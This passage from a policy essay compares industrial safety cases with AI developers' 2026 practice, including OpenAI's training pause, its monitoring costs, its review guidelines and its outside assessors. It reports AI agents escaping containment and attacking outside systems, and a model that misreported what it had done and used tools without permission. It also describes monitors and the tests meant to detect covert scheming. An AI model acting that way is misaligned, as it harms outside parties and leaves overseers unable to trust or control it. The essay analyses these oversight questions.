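An accepted safety case also did not guarantee good maintenance. Between 2004 and 2007, HSE inspected maintenance on nearly 100 installations, all of which needed an accepted safety case to operate, and found widespread weaknesses in the upkeep of safety-critical equipment.

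Researchers who have looked for better evidence have found little. Leveson complained in 2011 that most papers on safety cases offered opinions or advice on preparing one, and no data on whether they work. In *Should healthcare providers do safety cases?* (2016), Sujan, Habli and colleagues reviewed practice in six British industries. They reported criticism that safety cases had sometimes encouraged box-ticking, and suggested that hospitals might do better to use them to set out risks than to prove acceptable safety to a regulator.

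A controlled study would be difficult because governments usually impose safety cases on a whole industry at once, after a disaster, and the accidents they are meant to prevent are so rare that a country may go decades without one. The Californian researchers who measured the effect of random inspections could count ordinary injuries, which happen every year at many workplaces.

### Warnings before OpenAI's pause

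Between July and September 2026, AI agents at OpenAI repeatedly escaped the environments meant to contain them and reached or attacked outside systems without being told to. These incidents led to the company's use of safety cases.

Frenkel, Volz and Freedman (2026) reported in the New York Times article *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security* that two OpenAI employees had warned top executives months earlier that nobody was properly monitoring the newest models during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so the models could be released on time. The employees said OpenAI added no further security measures. They spoke anonymously, but the newspaper saw the messages.

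If this account is right, the executives weighed a precaution against a release date and chose the date. The employees could object but couldn't stop the tests. Nothing in the account suggests that anyone estimated how much the extra monitoring would reduce the risk or delay the release. Under a law like Britain's, OpenAI would have had the same trouble defending itself as the National Coal Board in *Edwards*.

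Ten days after the article appeared, OpenAI said publicly that it welcomes internal criticism, in a dispute over its dismissal of three safety researchers. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reports the company as saying that debates about safety happen daily and are essential to making the right decisions. OpenAI said it had dismissed the three for mishandling sensitive information and had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. The researchers warned in an open letter that the dismissals could discourage others from speaking. They could have that effect even if OpenAI's account is true, because an employee deciding whether to object to a training run knows only that three colleagues who worked on safety have lost their jobs.

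### The pause in August

On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. In reinforcement learning, a model practises tasks and developers reward the results they want. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) attributes the pause to the attack on Hugging Face and to early evidence that the forthcoming Astra model might reach the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity in OpenAI's safety framework.

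OpenAI used the time to strengthen its research environments, test them by attacking them, and extend its monitoring. It kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer while it trained smaller models to see how they behaved and whether the safeguards worked. Many other jobs stayed paused until staff could move them to more secure systems. OpenAI acknowledged significant costs and delays to its research.

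BusinessToday's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup* quotes Amelia Glaese, a vice president at OpenAI, as saying that people would be unable to continue their work for "as long as it takes" to meet the new requirements. At the same time, the chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, spoke of an incredible urgency to advance and to prepare for similar development elsewhere. OpenAI reported in its September post *Path to Astra* that it had restarted its largest run on 28 August.

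OpenAI's decision to stop compares well with the handling of the Nimrod, because the company gave up something valuable and collected evidence before it restarted the largest run. But it stopped only after its agents had attacked someone, and it decided for itself when the evidence was good enough.

### What the monitoring costs

OpenAI estimates that monitoring a model adds 20% to the computing power needed to run it. Automated classifiers continuously check the model's activity and pass suspicious cases to other AI systems for investigation. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the work.

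The 20% applies only to the inference the company monitors. If it monitors £500 million worth a year, the monitoring costs £100 million. At £2 million per death prevented, an economist who weighs cost and safety evenly would want the monitoring to prevent at least 50 expected deaths a year, or other harm of the same value. With a disproportion factor of 10, the company would have to pay for the monitoring if it prevented five. If the danger were human extinction, preventing five expected deaths would mean lowering the probability of extinction by about 1 in 1.6 billion.

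OpenAI published the 20% figure but not an estimate of how much harm the monitoring prevents, and an ALARP decision needs both. Without that estimate, nobody can tell whether a company that stopped at 20% had done enough or should go to 40%.

### The guidelines of 28 September

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, proposes that developers be required to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI would like these to be full safety cases but calls that an "aspirational north star", because new capabilities make such a case harder to argue for AI models than for aircraft or reactors.

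The journalist Bu Shuqing describes the procedure in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* ("OpenAI publishes safety guidelines for AI training"). The training team has to cover how it trains the model to behave as intended, contains it and monitors it. Someone else then writes a dissent report, looking for flaws in the argument and independently estimating the risk, and the training team has to respond. The document goes to senior leaders, including a head or vice president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist. Each of them can veto the run.

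The senior leader in charge of a run is directly responsible for its safety case, and OpenAI considers this in performance reviews. Auditors and oversight bodies such as the Safety and Security Committee get access to the documents. If someone discovers a problem that might undermine a safety case, the company has to be ready to pause all affected training immediately. A run also pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time.

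Much of this would have helped with the Nimrod. QinetiQ approved the Nimrod's safety case without reading it, which is harder for a dissenter who has to write a report. The case left 40% of its hazards open without explanation, and a training team that has to reply to the dissenter couldn't do that so easily. The dissent report also addresses Leveson's criticism, because it gives someone the job of showing that the run is unsafe.

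Three vetoes give less protection than they appear to, because the reviewers work for the same company, read the same documents and may share the same assumptions. If each had an even chance of spotting a fatal flaw, and they judged independently, the chance that at least one would spot it would be 87.5%. BAE, the ministry and QinetiQ were separate organisations, yet all three let the Nimrod's safety case through. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Mowshowitz would also give vetoes to the board and to technical staff, so that the power to stop a run is not concentrated at one level of management.

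Mowshowitz thinks the guidelines would be a great improvement if OpenAI followed them in full, but he doubts that doing so would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI. He worries about relying on a list of known dangers, and he wants OpenAI to count a model's attempt to misbehave as an incident even when a safeguard stops it. The Nimrod fleet had a similar warning in November 2004, when a hot-air duct on another aircraft ruptured without destroying it.

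The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the guidelines apply only to reinforcement learning, not to a model's release or its use inside the company. A developer could follow them without ever justifying its decision to start pretraining.

### No rule for stopping

Neither Bu's account nor Mowshowitz's outline of the guidelines mentions a rule for when cost justifies stopping risk reduction. The guidelines seem to have no equivalent of the gross disproportion test and no numerical limit on residual risk. Each reviewer apparently decides what is safe enough.

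That could make the guidelines stricter than ALARP, because a reviewer may veto a run without showing that more safety would be worth its cost. It could also make them weaker, since the same reviewer may approve a run because a rival is catching up, without showing that the measures the team left out would have cost too much. A British duty holder who leaves out a measure on those grounds has to be able to defend that judgement in court.

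The security researcher Sean Heelan, whom Mowshowitz quotes, objects that OpenAI assumes its reinforcement learning must happen and then tries to minimise the incidents. He thinks developers should have to guarantee that they won't interfere with other people's systems, and that if they can't train models under that condition, it is their problem. Heelan wants a fixed limit, while OpenAI's approach as he describes it resembles ALARP, in which the activity is taken for granted and the aim is to make it safer.

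Mowshowitz's answer depends on how bad the damage could get. He would accept some expected damage if OpenAI could pay for it and did, since a company that has to pay for all the harm it causes has a reason to weigh that harm properly. He regards catastrophic risks as very different because no company can compensate people for a catastrophe.

### The model OpenAI did not release

OpenAI also cancelled its planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor, because it did not always tell users honestly what it had or hadn't done. Jain said it was also more likely to go ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools even when that might be unsafe.

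The pause in August followed an attack, but this decision followed tests run before the release. The people who had the results were able to stop the release. It is the clearest example in 2026 of a developer refusing to go ahead because of how a model behaved in tests.

OpenAI gave up less than the cancellation of a flagship model suggests. GPT-6 Astra was less than a month old and still available, and OpenAI hoped to use the same base model for further training. Sam Altman described the decision as part of the "normal course" of business, because the model would not have been good for users. If he was right, safety and commercial interest both favored cancellation, since people don't want an assistant that lies about its work. Leveson says the two often align. The cancellation doesn't show what OpenAI would do with a model that customers loved but that carried a small chance of catastrophe.

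OpenAI gave up some of its competitive position. Mowshowitz thought the cancellation left Anthropic clearly ahead with its Opus 5.5 model, and he suggested that Anthropic respond by holding back its next large models until the end of the year, unless a rival caught up. He wanted Anthropic to do this without announcing a commitment, because of concerns about competition law.

GPT-6.1 Astra was not among the models whose training OpenAI had halted a few days earlier. *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* ("OpenAI reveals a loss-of-control scare"), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that the halt covered the training and evaluation of OpenAI's most capable models and lasted 11 days. OpenAI published its guidelines during the halt and said it was still putting them into practice. The halt therefore can't have resulted from the new procedure, and the company had at most a few days to apply it before restarting.

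### OpenAI's account in November

OpenAI had made safety cases part of its process by the time it published *Managing frontier AI risk* on 18 November 2026. It requires a safety review before a model moves from research to use by its own staff, and again before release to the public. It also conducts frontier training without live internet access. OpenAI admits that its requirements "slow the pace of model releases" but believes they let it proceed with more confidence.

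OpenAI doesn't separate the delay caused by safety cases from the delay caused by rebuilding its systems. It also doesn't fully specify who can block a decision. Its Safety Advisory Group "may" review decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them. Because OpenAI can choose to skip this review, it is a weaker check than HSE's power over an oil platform.

### Anthropic's six-week delay

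Anthropic delayed pretraining new frontier models by six weeks in November. It told TechCrunch that the decision was independent of any safety incidents, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). OpenAI's halts, by contrast, came after things had gone wrong.

The delay also came early enough to affect everything that follows, and it leaves time for the early safety argument that Feakins and colleagues want. But if the leading companies are only about three months apart, a six-week delay uses up about half of Anthropic's lead.

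It is still hard to judge how much Anthropic gave up by announcing a six-week delay, because the company lost nothing if it would not have been ready before January anyway. The delay shows that a developer can wait without an accident prompting it, but it does not show that a safety case caused the wait.

### Outsiders who can look and outsiders who can stop

On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four independent assessors (Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire) to complement its safety cases. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz welcomes the choice but argues that the arrangement falls short of Altman's September promise to give outside evaluators the same access as employees.

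Apollo is sending six people for four months to examine whether OpenAI's models could secretly work against the company and whether its safeguards would detect this. They will test four claims: that training didn't reward such behaviour, that strong tests don't provoke it, that the models haven't attempted it during internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. A safety case for the models would need much the same claims, so if Apollo finds one of them false, OpenAI will know which part of its argument has failed.

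Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, including evidence behind Apollo's conclusions, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the cuts affect what readers can judge. It can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. For example, if a researcher told Apollo that a manager had dismissed a warning, readers might never learn of it.

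These terms are much better than QinetiQ's on the Nimrod, where it never clarified what it was supposed to do as adviser. But the right to publish criticism doesn't include a veto, so OpenAI may continue training regardless of the reports' findings.

A court might be able to stop an AI project. In late September, Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, asked for an emergency order halting the development of ChatGPT until it had safeguards approved by a third party. Mowshowitz was unsure whether the case had merit, and others doubted that it was compatible with constitutional protection of free speech.

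Under OpenAI's November proposal for capability thresholds, the safety argument would come before the decision, which did not happen with the Nimrod or with OpenAI's tests before July. РБК-Україна's *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати* reports that the proposal is partly meant to stop careful companies from losing out commercially.

The proposal would work only if someone could tell when a model was about to reach a threshold. InfoCom reports that OpenAI's figures for perplexity, its preferred measure, come from its internal code, so outsiders can't verify them. Pachocki admits that the figures are hard to compare between laboratories. OpenAI also hasn't specified who would enforce the thresholds or what role governments would have.
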